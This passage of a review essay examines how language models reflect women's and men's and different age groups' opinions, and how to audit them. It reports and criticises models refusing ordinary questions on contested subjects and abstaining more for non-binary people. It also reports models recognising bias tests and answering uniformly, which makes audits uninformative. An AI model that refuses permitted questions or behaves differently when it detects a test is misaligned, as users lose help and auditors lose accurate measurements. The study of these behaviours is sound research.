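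Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied Mistral-7B using groups defined by two traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. The study included combinations of age and party but not gender. In one part of the model, groups with similar opinions in Pew surveys had similar internal representations, but this information hardly affected the model's answers. Replacing the whole identity in a prompt with another moved the predicted opinions by less than 2% of their error.

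Robbani then trained a simple statistical model to predict survey answers from that part of Mistral. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to real answers than Mistral's own, but they were almost useless for telling which groups supported a policy more than others. This could happen if the statistical model had mainly learned what a typical respondent says. A method that uses a model's internals may improve average accuracy and still fail to distinguish young Democrats from older ones.

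### Simulating several people in each group

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to reduce flattening without retraining a model or using survey answers. For each question and country, their method divides the population into groups. Every group has an age and a gender, and the method uses a language model to determine whether education, religion or ethnicity is also relevant. It then generates several perspectives for each group, predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective, and averages the distributions.

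The researchers tested it on 28,763 combinations of a question and a country. At the country level, it reduced the distance from real opinion by 8% to 26%, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with an earlier method that uses one model per broad community. For countries with suitable data, they also compared the predictions with the answers of real people who shared a group's traits, such as age, gender and religion. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, generating several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance from 0.38 to 0.27.

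This is better evidence about gender and age than a country average, in which errors for women and men can cancel out. But it covers combinations of traits and gives no separate result for either gender or any age group. In a related test on health and environmental questions, adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the distance by 0.199, compared with only 0.023 on the full set of questions. Age and gender alone therefore predicted opinion on health poorly.

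The method also worked best when it weighted every group equally. If the group predictions were accurate, weighting them by the groups' true sizes would give the best national estimate. The researchers found larger errors for larger groups, which helps explain the result. Their estimates of group size are also rough, because they multiply the shares of each trait as if, for example, age and religion were unrelated. The method can therefore give an accurate national figure even if its figures for women or older people are wrong.

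### Stated views, stated ages and guesses

Even if a model could represent women or older people accurately, there would need to be a reason for it to do so in an ordinary conversation. The case for steering is strongest when users state the perspective they want. If someone says that cutting emissions matters most to them and asks what follows for nuclear power, the model should reason from that value. It doesn't have to guess what women or young people think, and the user can correct it if it misunderstands. The main drawback is that tailoring can reinforce people's existing views.

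A stated age is more ambiguous. If a 70-year-old asks for an exercise plan, a good answer should take her age into account, because it affects the risks. If she asks whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, her age is a poor reason to change the answer. This question had one of the widest age gaps in the surveys described earlier, but 24% of Americans aged 55 and over still said that changing one's gender was acceptable. A model that assumed she shared her age group's most common view would therefore be wrong for about one in four people her age.

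She might instead ask what people her age think. This is a factual question, best answered with survey percentages and the survey's country and year. Answering in character as a typical older person would hide the minority view and encourage the flattening that Williams and colleagues measured. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that defining people by their demographic traits can make a trait look like the source of their opinions, and cite 2025 research by Wang and others on this risk.

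The case for adjusting a model's opinions to the user's gender is weakest when the model guesses that gender from what the user writes. The guess may be wrong, and even knowing the user's gender for certain improves the match with their views only slightly on most questions. The adjustment could also make the match worse. In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, models that were correctly given the profile "woman" became less like women in how they judged offensiveness. A stereotype could enter twice, first if the model takes questions about childcare as a sign that the user is a woman, and again when it chooses an answer to suit women. Users never see the guess, so they cannot correct it.

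Defenders of such guesses could reply that people routinely adapt to their audience and that constant questions about preferences would be tiresome. That is a fair argument for adjusting vocabulary or level of detail, but a model can do this from the conversation itself, without assigning the user a gender. Protecting children is a separate reason to estimate age. It requires only a judgement about whether the user is likely to be a minor, and it justifies safety settings, not different opinions for people aged 30 and 70.

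Guessing a user's gender or age also raises legal questions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company's stored guess about an identifiable user is personal data, even if the guess is wrong. People can ask to see such data and have errors corrected, which is difficult if the guess exists only as a pattern in a model's internal calculations.

Equal-treatment law depends on the country and the service. A 2004 EU directive prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exception that let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on accurate statistics. A company therefore cannot assume that a real average difference between women and men justifies treating a customer differently. The directive exempts media content and advertising, and it is unclear how it would apply to a chatbot that expressed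 different opinions to women and men. Giving women worse information about loans would be a much clearer problem. EU-wide rules on age discrimination mainly cover employment, though some countries go further.

Wu and colleagues intend their method for estimating the opinions of populations. They say that nobody should use demographic traits to target individuals or justify decisions about protected groups, and that the method's results should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

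### Steering by values or past ratings

Developers who want to adapt a model to individuals can use better information than gender or age. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which people's values or past ratings predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. Demographic steering gives the same prompt to two women who disagree about nuclear power, while prompts based on what each woman said mattered to her would differ.

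In *Beyond a Global Norm*, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) used PRISM participants' ratings to infer how sensitive each person was to six kinds of toxic language, such as insults and threats. They tried seven ways of adapting a Llama model's responses to these profiles without retraining the model. All seven narrowed the gap in toxicity between the model's responses and those people had preferred, by 28% to 47%.

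Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt produced the largest overall improvement, but the improvements matched each person's particular sensitivities little better than chance. The method had mostly made the responses milder for everyone, much as demographic profiles had raised politeness ratings for nearly every group. Four other methods adapted more closely to individuals but improved the responses less overall.

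The benefits also varied by age. One method worked best for people aged 18 to 24 and those aged 65 and over, and less well for those aged 55 to 64, though some groups were small. The study did not report results by gender. Diaconescu and colleagues caution that the inferred profiles may reflect which toxic responses people happened to see, or errors in the software that scored those responses, as much as people's real sensitivity.

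Asking people about their values avoids having to infer them from gender or age, but the answers may be more sensitive than either trait. EU data protection law gives extra protection to political opinions and religious beliefs, but not to gender or age. A chatbot can reduce the privacy risk by asking about a value only when it would change the answer, and by not keeping the reply after the conversation.

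## When models decline to answer or present several views

A chatbot can avoid speaking for women, men or any generation by declining to take a side or by presenting several views, but neither is automatically neutral. For example, many families disagree about whether young children suffer when their mother works full-time. The question is partly factual, because researchers can compare how children develop. But people also disagree about how to weigh time at home against income and a career, and about why anyone should ask this of mothers and not fathers.

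A chatbot could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | In outline |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model writes that it cannot discuss the subject, and stops there. |
| Declined verdict, with reasons | The model summarises the research, explains that the rest depends on what a family values, and declines to choose for the user. |
| Survey of views | The model sets out the main positions and the case for each: good childcare serves children well, a parent should be at home at first, or long hours by either parent are the problem. |
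| Direct answer | The model writes "usually not", because studies have mostly found small average effects that vary with the child's age, the family's income and the quality of care. |

Refusals and declined verdicts are both forms of abstention, but a parent learns something from a declined verdict and nothing from a refusal.

### How often models decline

In their European comparison, Wightman and colleagues asked every model 53 questions, 20 times each, counting alternative wordings as separate questions. The refusal rate, which includes invalid answers, ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

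For eight questions, at least one model gave no usable answer in any of its 20 attempts, so the researchers left those questions out of their main comparison. Most of these questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the ten models. The rates for the dropped questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | All 53 questions | Eight dropped questions | Other 45 questions |
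|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 71% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 88% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 58% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning effort) | 11.2% | 10% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 28% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 28% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 3% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer the eight questions nearly every time but seldom declined the rest, so its refusals clearly depended on the subject. Mistral Medium declined about one time in ten on both sets, which looks more like a general tendency to decline or trouble with the format. Models from the same developer also differed widely, including the two versions of Claude Opus.

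People skip some of the same questions, though much less often. The two that survey respondents most often left unanswered, both among the eight, asked them to place themselves on a left–right scale (14.9%) and to say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%).

Dropping the harassment question could affect the results for gender. If the models' answers to it were closer to women's than to men's by 0.10, including it would widen the average gap of 0.0095 by about 0.002, or roughly a quarter. The method can also hide refusals on the remaining questions, because a model that declined 19 times and answered once would be scored on that one answer.

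These rates do not measure how often a chatbot would decline to answer a parent who asked about work and childcare. The survey requires answers on a numerical scale, and a model may refuse to rate how often women exaggerate but still discuss the evidence at length.

### Declining for one group and not another

A model may also decline more often when a question concerns a particular group. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans and 16 models to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical feature, such as broad shoulders. They used 316 features.

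The models abstained far more often when the question was about a non-binary person. A typical reply was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, "just like anyone else". The same is true of women and men, but the models usually gave ratings for them. Nearly all the abstentions came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. The base versions of those open models rarely abstained, which suggests that post-training caused the abstentions.

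The models' abstentions are partly defensible, because the human raters agreed with one another least about non-binary people, so there may be less of a shared association to report. But a model that abstained for that reason could include that reason in its answer or give a middling rating. Some models instead chose 1, "not likely at all", as a form of protest. If a fifth of a model's answers were protests of this kind and the rest averaged 4, its average would fall to 3.4, which would understate how strongly the model associates the features with non-binary people.

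The task was about descriptions of bodies, not opinions, so the result may not carry over to questions about work and family, but the same check is easy to apply there. If a model readily answers "no" when asked whether children suffer because their father works full-time, but declines to answer the same question about their mother, it is treating mothers' work as more doubtful.

Differences in the evidence can justify different responses. For instance, there may be more research on mothers' jobs than on fathers'. The model should then explain what researchers know about each, since users can learn from a gap in the evidence.

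### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules have discouraged its models from avoiding topics for some time. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier version of the Model Spec as saying "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* explains that the company meant that version to cover every reason for refusing a request. A flat refusal to discuss working mothers would be hard to justify under such rules, because the subject is sensitive but not dangerous to discuss.

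In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, whereas tone and style can adapt to hints in the conversation. A user can therefore ask for the strongest case against mothers working full-time and get it, but the model should not favour one side because the user seems to be a young woman or an older man.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the Model Spec adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. That context may include signs of a user's age or gender. The new version also makes human agency one of its five values, meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that declines to give a parent a verdict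 could do this only if it also offered good information.

Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One such case is a question that mixes research findings with beliefs about family life.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people on both sides of deep moral and political divides. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally avoid volunteering opinions about them. It also wants Claude to avoid false balance and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. On the question about mothers, Claude would therefore state the research findings directly and withhold its opinion only on how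 a family ought to live.

Neither company limits these principles to party politics. When OpenAI's researchers tested the Model Spec with the public, their prompts included one about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about being gay, and one from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women.

### What members of the public ask for

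OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's rules, called the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, without reading the Model Spec. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty, but lower on the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result, postponed other proposals and rejected the rest.

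The participants varied in age and gender, but OpenAI reported agreement only for the whole group, which could hide a gap between women and men. The company has released the data, so researchers could check for one.

Participants' agreement with the ranking also doesn't fully show that they agree with the rules. OpenAI points out that its ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Participants also judged single responses without considering wider effects, such as one chatbot nudging millions of people in the same direction. On contested questions, a direct answer may please the person who asked but reduce the variety of opinion overall.

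### Keeping or removing the disagreement

Rankings show which response people prefer but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) therefore collected reasons from the same group of participants. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

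Hitzig and colleagues released a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

For the prompt from the manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead, the core version omits two criteria found in the full version. One requires the model to state a clear moral objection to discriminating against women, and the other calls for a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. The core version requires the model to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging adverts aimed only at men. A model trained on it would learn what to include but not that people disagreed about whether to reproach the manager.

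On other prompts, the model must take one side of a disagreement. For the parent who wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay", the core version requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones and to use a tone that avoids personal opinions. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably find these two requirements hard to reconcile.

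Averaging can remove a difference between women and men in the same way. Suppose participants rate two criteria for the question about working mothers. Women rate "discuss fathers' working hours too" at 8 on average and men rate it at −2, so its overall average is 3. Both groups rate "cite studies" at 4. If the core version has room for only one more criterion, it will include "cite studies", although women rate the other criterion twice as high.

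Using the full version to score responses further disadvantages criteria that participants wrote themselves. Only the person who wrote such a criterion rated it, and the scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. This reasonably protects against odd suggestions, but it also reduces the weight of any concern the researchers did not think to list.

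Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons with the full version and 76% with the core version. The shorter core version predicts the crowd's ranking as well as the full version does, but these results are little evidence of whether it serves people who disagree with the crowd.

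Like OpenAI's earlier report, *CoVal* gives no results by gender or age, although it recommends reporting subgroups where preferences conflict. About 17 people contributed to a typical prompt, perhaps half of them women, which is too few to compare women with men on one prompt. Researchers could pool many prompts on a topic, such as family life or medical advice, and look for consistent differences.

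### When declining is fair

Abstention is easiest to defend when people agree on the facts but differ about values, and when nobody has to act on the answer. Someone who wonders whether family life was better in the 1950s loses little if a model lays out the considerations and lets them decide. Abstaining also avoids the problem described earlier, in which training can turn a slim majority's preference into the answer nearly everyone receives.

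The case for declining to answer is weaker when the user has to make a decision. For example, a mother may have a full-time job offer that expires on Friday and ask a chatbot whether her two-year-old will suffer if she accepts. If the chatbot refuses to discuss it, she has to rely on what she already believes or what her relatives tell her. The refusal takes no side between opinions, but it favours whatever happens by default, which here is that the offer lapses.

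Declining to answer can also hurt some people more than others. If a model won't discuss whether a mother should work, a woman with a friend who studies child development can ask the friend, but one whose whole family disapproves of her working may have no other source of advice. Because people put this question to mothers more than to fathers, refusing to answer it withholds help mainly from women, even if the model refuses everyone who asks.

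Defenders of abstention could answer that giving a verdict is riskier. A chatbot knows little about the child, the job or the childcare, and if it leans the wrong way it will mislead many families. People may also trust a fluent answer more than they should. These are good reasons not to tell the mother what to do, but they don't justify withholding the research findings or avoiding helping her think.

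A better response would answer the factual part directly, including how uncertain the findings are and which children they cover. The model could then ask what worries her most and explain how each choice would affect that concern. She would still make the decision, but with more information. If she asked for a recommendation, the model could give a conditional one, for example that the job looks reasonable if she trusts the childcare and the hours are predictable.

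Neutrality is less appropriate for some questions. The manager who wants to avoid hiring women is asking for help with discrimination, which is illegal in many countries. A model that surveyed the arguments for and against hiring women would make his plan seem more respectable than it is. The model is right to decline, and the participants in *CoVal* wanted it to explain why.

Abstention can also lower a model's alignment scores, as it may have done in the experiment with a public constitution described earlier. This is a problem for a model that stands in for survey respondents, which should answer as they would, but not necessarily for one that advises them.

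### Choosing views by position

By presenting several views, a model can respond to a question without refusing or endorsing a single answer, but someone still has to choose which views to include. Labeling them by group, with one paragraph on what women think and another on what men think, would hide the disagreement within each group.

It is better to organise the overview by position and reason, and to use gender and age only to check that nothing is missing. The table gives invented figures for the question about working mothers.

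| Main view | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Good childcare serves children well | 35% | 40% |
| A parent should be at home at first | 25% | 35% |
| Long hours by either parent are the problem | 15% | 20% |
| What fathers do at home matters more than mothers' jobs | 25% | 5% |

An overview with only the first three positions would include the main view of 85% of people, but the share would be 95% for men and only 75% for women. Adding the fourth position would fix this. The model would not need to call it the women's view, because three quarters of women hold a different view and one in six of the people who hold the fourth position are men.

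A model that never mentions gender can leave out useful information. If a view is five times as common among women as among men, a user may want to know that, particularly if the view comes from experiences that men rarely have. The model can report both percentages, which shows the difference without suggesting that all women agree.

The balance also depends on how finely the model divides the positions. If it splits the first view into one paragraph on nurseries and another on grandparents, the case for childcare fills two of the five paragraphs, even though people's opinions haven't changed. Wu and Bodhwani note this effect in systems that combine several perspectives with equal weight. They also distinguish between showing how common each view is and giving every view equal visibility. Either can be defensible, but a reader who sees four paragraphs of equal length may assume that the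 four views are equally popular. Briefly stating how many people hold each view would prevent that.

### Testing whether an overview is complete

Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures of an overview. Coverage is the share of people's views that appear in the model's response. Validity is the share of views in the response that people hold. The three-position overview above has a coverage of 3/4 and a validity of 3/3. If the model added the fourth position and one that nobody supports, coverage would rise to 4/4 but validity would fall to 4/5. Using both measures stops a model from improving its score by listing every opinion it can generate.

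One existing test uses real people's opinions, in their own words, on 60 questions, 45 of them from the PRISM dataset. For each question, it groups people by opinion, which fits the approach above. A judge model then predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a response would represent each person, and the test averages these scores within each opinion group. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used the test to evaluate models they had trained to present a wider range of views.

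The scoring is less suited to responses that present several views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic point out that the judge estimates whether a single user would feel that the entire response represents their view. Any one reader will reject most of the views in an overview. If two groups of readers hold opposed opinions, a one-sided answer might score 5 with one group and 1 with the other, while a fair overview might score 3 with both. Both responses average 3, so a plain average would not distinguish them. Asking people whether an overview states their view fairly somewhere would be a better test.

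The test can also miss a gap between women and men. If a model omits the fourth position in the table, researchers will see the omission in that opinion group's low score, but they would have to compare scores by gender to learn that most of the people affected are women.

Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 review found no Overton study at subgroup level, and they propose a test to fill this gap. Researchers would put the same contested question to large samples of several groups, ask for more than one perspective, and record which perspectives each group considers relevant or defensible. They could then calculate coverage and validity for each group and measure how much the groups' lists overlap.

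The way researchers collect the perspectives would matter as much as the scoring. Even a varied group of participants cannot reveal what a model left out if they only choose from a list it wrote. Open questions avoid this problem but need reasonably large samples. If 5% of older women hold a position, a sample of 30 older women has a 21% chance of including nobody who holds it, while a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. Researchers would also have to check an automated judge against people's own assessments, especially for unfamiliar positions. Under Wu and Bodhwani's proposal, a view would count only if members of the group supported it, so adding an opinion that people merely associate with women or older people would not improve a model's score.

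## How to audit a model for gender and age differences

An audit of a model's opinions has seven steps: state the claim, choose the people and questions, obtain human answers, query the model, score each group, estimate the uncertainty, and report the result. The details matter because the gender gaps described so far are often around 0.01, and a careless audit can easily produce a gap that large by itself.

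### Stating the claim

A testable claim about a model's fairness names the model version, the kind of answer, the groups, the place, the date and the subject. "The model is fair to women" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test whether a model's answers on energy policy are equally close to those of American women and men in 2026 when the prompt contains no profile. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also stating which form of pluralism the model is meant to achieve, because each form needs different evidence.

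Which answers the auditor collects depends on the claim being tested. To test a chatbot's default opinions, the auditor collects one set of answers from the model and compares it with women's answers and with men's. To test a tool that simulates survey respondents, the auditor has the model answer as a woman and then as a man, and compares each set of answers with those of real people of that gender.

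A match with the whole population supports neither kind of claim. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose answer A. The model reverses these shares, choosing A 20% of the time when answering as the first group and 80% when answering as the second. Overall, the people and the model both choose A 50% of the time, but the total variation distance, which on a two-answer question is the difference in the share choosing A, is 0.6 for each group. A chatbot with one default can also match the total without matching either group, as in the earlier nuclear example.

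Errors in the mix of people in a sample can also cancel errors in their answers. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) describes a population split equally between two groups, with 30% support for a policy in one and 70% in the other, or 50% overall. A simulated sample draws 70% of its people from the first group and overstates support in both groups by 10 points. Its total is 52%, only 2 points above the true figure. Correcting the mix raises the total to 60%, because the two errors no longer offset each other.

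### Choosing the people and the questions

Public surveys such as the European Social Survey already contain many of the answers an auditor needs. The auditor should record when the survey took place, whom it reached and how it weighted respondents. A less famous survey may be better. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly because models have probably been trained on the World Values Survey's questions and results.

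The auditor should finalize the list of questions before seeing any of the model's answers, because a few questions can create or remove an average gap. The list should cover subjects on which women and men, or young and old people, are known to differ, and some on which they agree. Questions with a correct answer belong in a separate test of accuracy.

The survey must also be large enough. Since a model's gap cannot exceed the human one, a survey too small to detect the human gap cannot support a finding about the model. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is

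(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the typical share choosing an answer and *d* is the gap. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For a 5-point gap near 50%, the result is about 1,570 people per group.

To find out whether the gender gap differs between younger and older people, the auditor has to test for an interaction, which is a difference between two gaps. If women and men differ by 8 points among the young and 3 points among the old, the interaction is 5 points. The test splits women and men by age into four groups, each half as large as the original two, and combines the sampling error of all four. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people in total as detecting a simple gap of the same size.

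| Size of gap or interaction | People per group, two groups | Total, two groups | Total, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 200 | 780 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 | 3,140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,720 | 34,900 |

The smallest gap that a poll of 500 women and 500 men can reliably detect on a single question is about 9 points, which is wider than the 6-point average gap in Pew's 2019 survey. Uneven survey weights raise this minimum. Averaging over many questions lowers it, but by less than you would expect from the number of answers, because the 62,800 answers from 1,570 people who each answer 40 questions are not independent.

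Audits based on ratings of model responses involve a similar trade-off. If money is short, Homan and colleagues recommend having more people rate each conversation and giving each person fewer conversations.

### Why simulated respondents cannot replace people

If a language model generated the women's and men's answers to save money, the audit would compare one model's answers with another model's predictions about people. Generating more answers would not correct errors in those predictions. Hou and Wang suppose that 45% of people support a policy but a model generates supportive answers 50% of the time. With 100 generated answers, a 95% confidence interval would include the true figure 81% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it would do so only 11% of the time, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

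The errors are often large, too. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as people with given demographic traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gaps between groups 2.3 times their real size in an American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. In 28% of its comparisons on the World Values Survey, it produced a gap of at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 points or less. For example, real education groups differed by under 5 points on government responsibility for people's welfare, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

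Correcting simulated answers question by question does not make the simulated respondents realistic. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how far each real person's full set of answers to 100 questions was from that of the nearest simulated person, and compared this with the distance to the nearest other real person. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers even unusual people as well as a second human sample would. Across six models and two American surveys, the ratios were between 1.20 and 1.37. They were still between 1.13 and 1.23 after the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match the real share of people giving each answer on every question.

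Generated answers can still supplement human ones. In an example from Hou and Wang, a model predicts the answers of 900 people whose traits are known, and a researcher uses another 100 people's real answers to estimate and remove the model's error. The result is as precise as asking about 148 people directly. Real gains may be smaller, since their review describes a test in which the best-tuned correction helped as much as adding about 14% more respondents in one setting. Both estimates are trustworthy because the researchers used human answers to correct them.

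### Querying the model

The auditor should ask the model every question many times and in several wordings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 versions of each World Values Survey question and found that answers could change depending on how "organisation" was spelled or whether "God" was capitalized.

Adding new wordings of a question improves an estimate more than repeating the same wording. Suppose a model's support for a policy typically varies by 10 points from one wording to another. If the auditor collects 400 answers to a single wording, the estimate of the model's average support has a standard error of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Collecting 20 answers to each of 20 wordings takes the same number of requests and reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

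A language model can write the alternative wordings, but the prompt must include the answer options. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the incomplete opening of a survey question, it misinterpreted the question and wrote five versions that did not fit the original answers. The researchers therefore added the options to the prompt and had a model check whether they made sense as answers to each new version.

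Auditors also need to account for the order of the answer options. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they reversed it in half of their samples. Larger models are less sensitive to order but still affected. In the American survey used by Chen and colleagues, reversing the options changed about 10% of answers from two Claude models, compared with 1% to 3% from repeating the same prompt.

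The order of options also influences people. Hou and Wang point out that if the survey used a fixed order, averaging the model's answers over every order no longer reproduces the question people answered. An auditor can report the result for the original order next to the average.

### Scoring each group

An auditor can use either of the alignment scores described earlier, as long as the audit report names it. A model can score well even if it never gives an answer that some of the group chose. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group whose answers split 70%, 20% and 10% across three options, and a model whose answers split 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between them is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. The audit report should therefore also list any answer that a sizeable share of a group chose and the model never gave.

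A model can score lower for a group whose members disagree more, even when no other answer would suit that group better. The auditor should therefore also report, as a baseline, the best score that any single answer could achieve for each group, and how far the model falls short of it.

Agreement within a group also indicates whether the group is a useful category for the subject. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) applies the measure from *GRASP* to ratings of harmful content. Agreement was 0.253 among women and 0.243 between women and men, a ratio of 1.04. For Black raters, the figures were 0.257 and 0.230, a ratio of 1.12. Only the result for Black raters remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

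### Adjusting for education, religion and party

Women and men may differ in education, religion or political party, and any of these differences could produce a gender gap in alignment. Party differences may have produced one for text-davinci-003.

A regression that includes all the traits at once can separate their effects. Ali and colleagues analyzed ratings this way, including gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country in one regression and giving each participant a separate baseline. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) controls for differences between questions when measuring how well models predict groups' opinions. With that control, gender changed the prediction error by only about 0.001, while political ideology had the largest significant effects, especially at the conservative end.

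As with raters' sensitivity, the auditor should report the gap before and after adjusting for characteristics such as party and education. If some women join a party because of opinions shaped by their gender, comparing only women and men in the same party will hide part of the difference. Adjustment can also widen the gap if the model matches women worse than men of the same party and education, but women more often have the party or education that the model matches better.

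### Small groups and many comparisons

Results for small groups are unstable. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) describes several ways to steady them by borrowing information from other groups. One is partial pooling, which HUMAINE used. It combines a group's own result with the overall score, and gives the group's own result a weight of

*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*),

where *t* is how much groups' true scores typically differ from the overall score, *s* is how much people within a group typically differ from one another, and *n* is the size of the group. Suppose *t* is 0.02, *s* is 0.10 and the overall score is 0.70. If 25 women over 75 have an average score of 0.60, their own result gets a weight of one half, and the pooled estimate is 0.65. With 400 women it would be 0.61.

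Partial pooling can make a small group look closer to average even when the model really does match it badly, so the raw score and the number of people should appear next to the pooled score. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also warns that partial pooling does not address confounding. If the survey reached mainly well-educated older women, pooling will not make them represent other older women.

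Testing many groups and questions also makes false findings more likely. Even if there are no real gaps, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/*m*, the second with 5% × 2/*m* and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value at or below its threshold, then reports the gap for that test and for every test ranked before it.

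For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method counts the first three results as significant. Bonferroni would count only the first.

Tests of gender and age together need both precautions, as well as a correct count of the people involved. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) shows how the count can go wrong, using speech recognition errors by race and gender. When the researchers treated 4,282 recordings from only 105 people as separate observations, race and gender seemed to interact (p < 0.001). In an analysis by speaker, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the errors, and the researchers concluded that they had no good evidence of an interaction.

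The usual way to estimate uncertainty is a bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws a new sample from the respondents, recalculates the gap and measures how much it varies across samples. Wightman and colleagues drew 5,000 such samples. The auditor should sample people, keeping all of each person's answers together, rather than individual answers. If the claim is about energy policy in general, the auditor should also resample the questions, because different questions might have given a different result.

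### When the audit's design matters more than the bias

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) shows how easily an audit's results can reflect its own design. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The applications were identical except for names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking them.

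This reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The order of the applicants had a clearer effect. Those listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The difference was within the margin of error, so the order effect was at least comparable to any demographic effect, but not reliably larger.

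The format also affected what the audit could measure. When applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked everyone equally. They did the same when applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of fairness. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test.

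Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a serious mistake in one part of their study, where a change of wording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. The names in the two groups had been attached to different applications, and comparing the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

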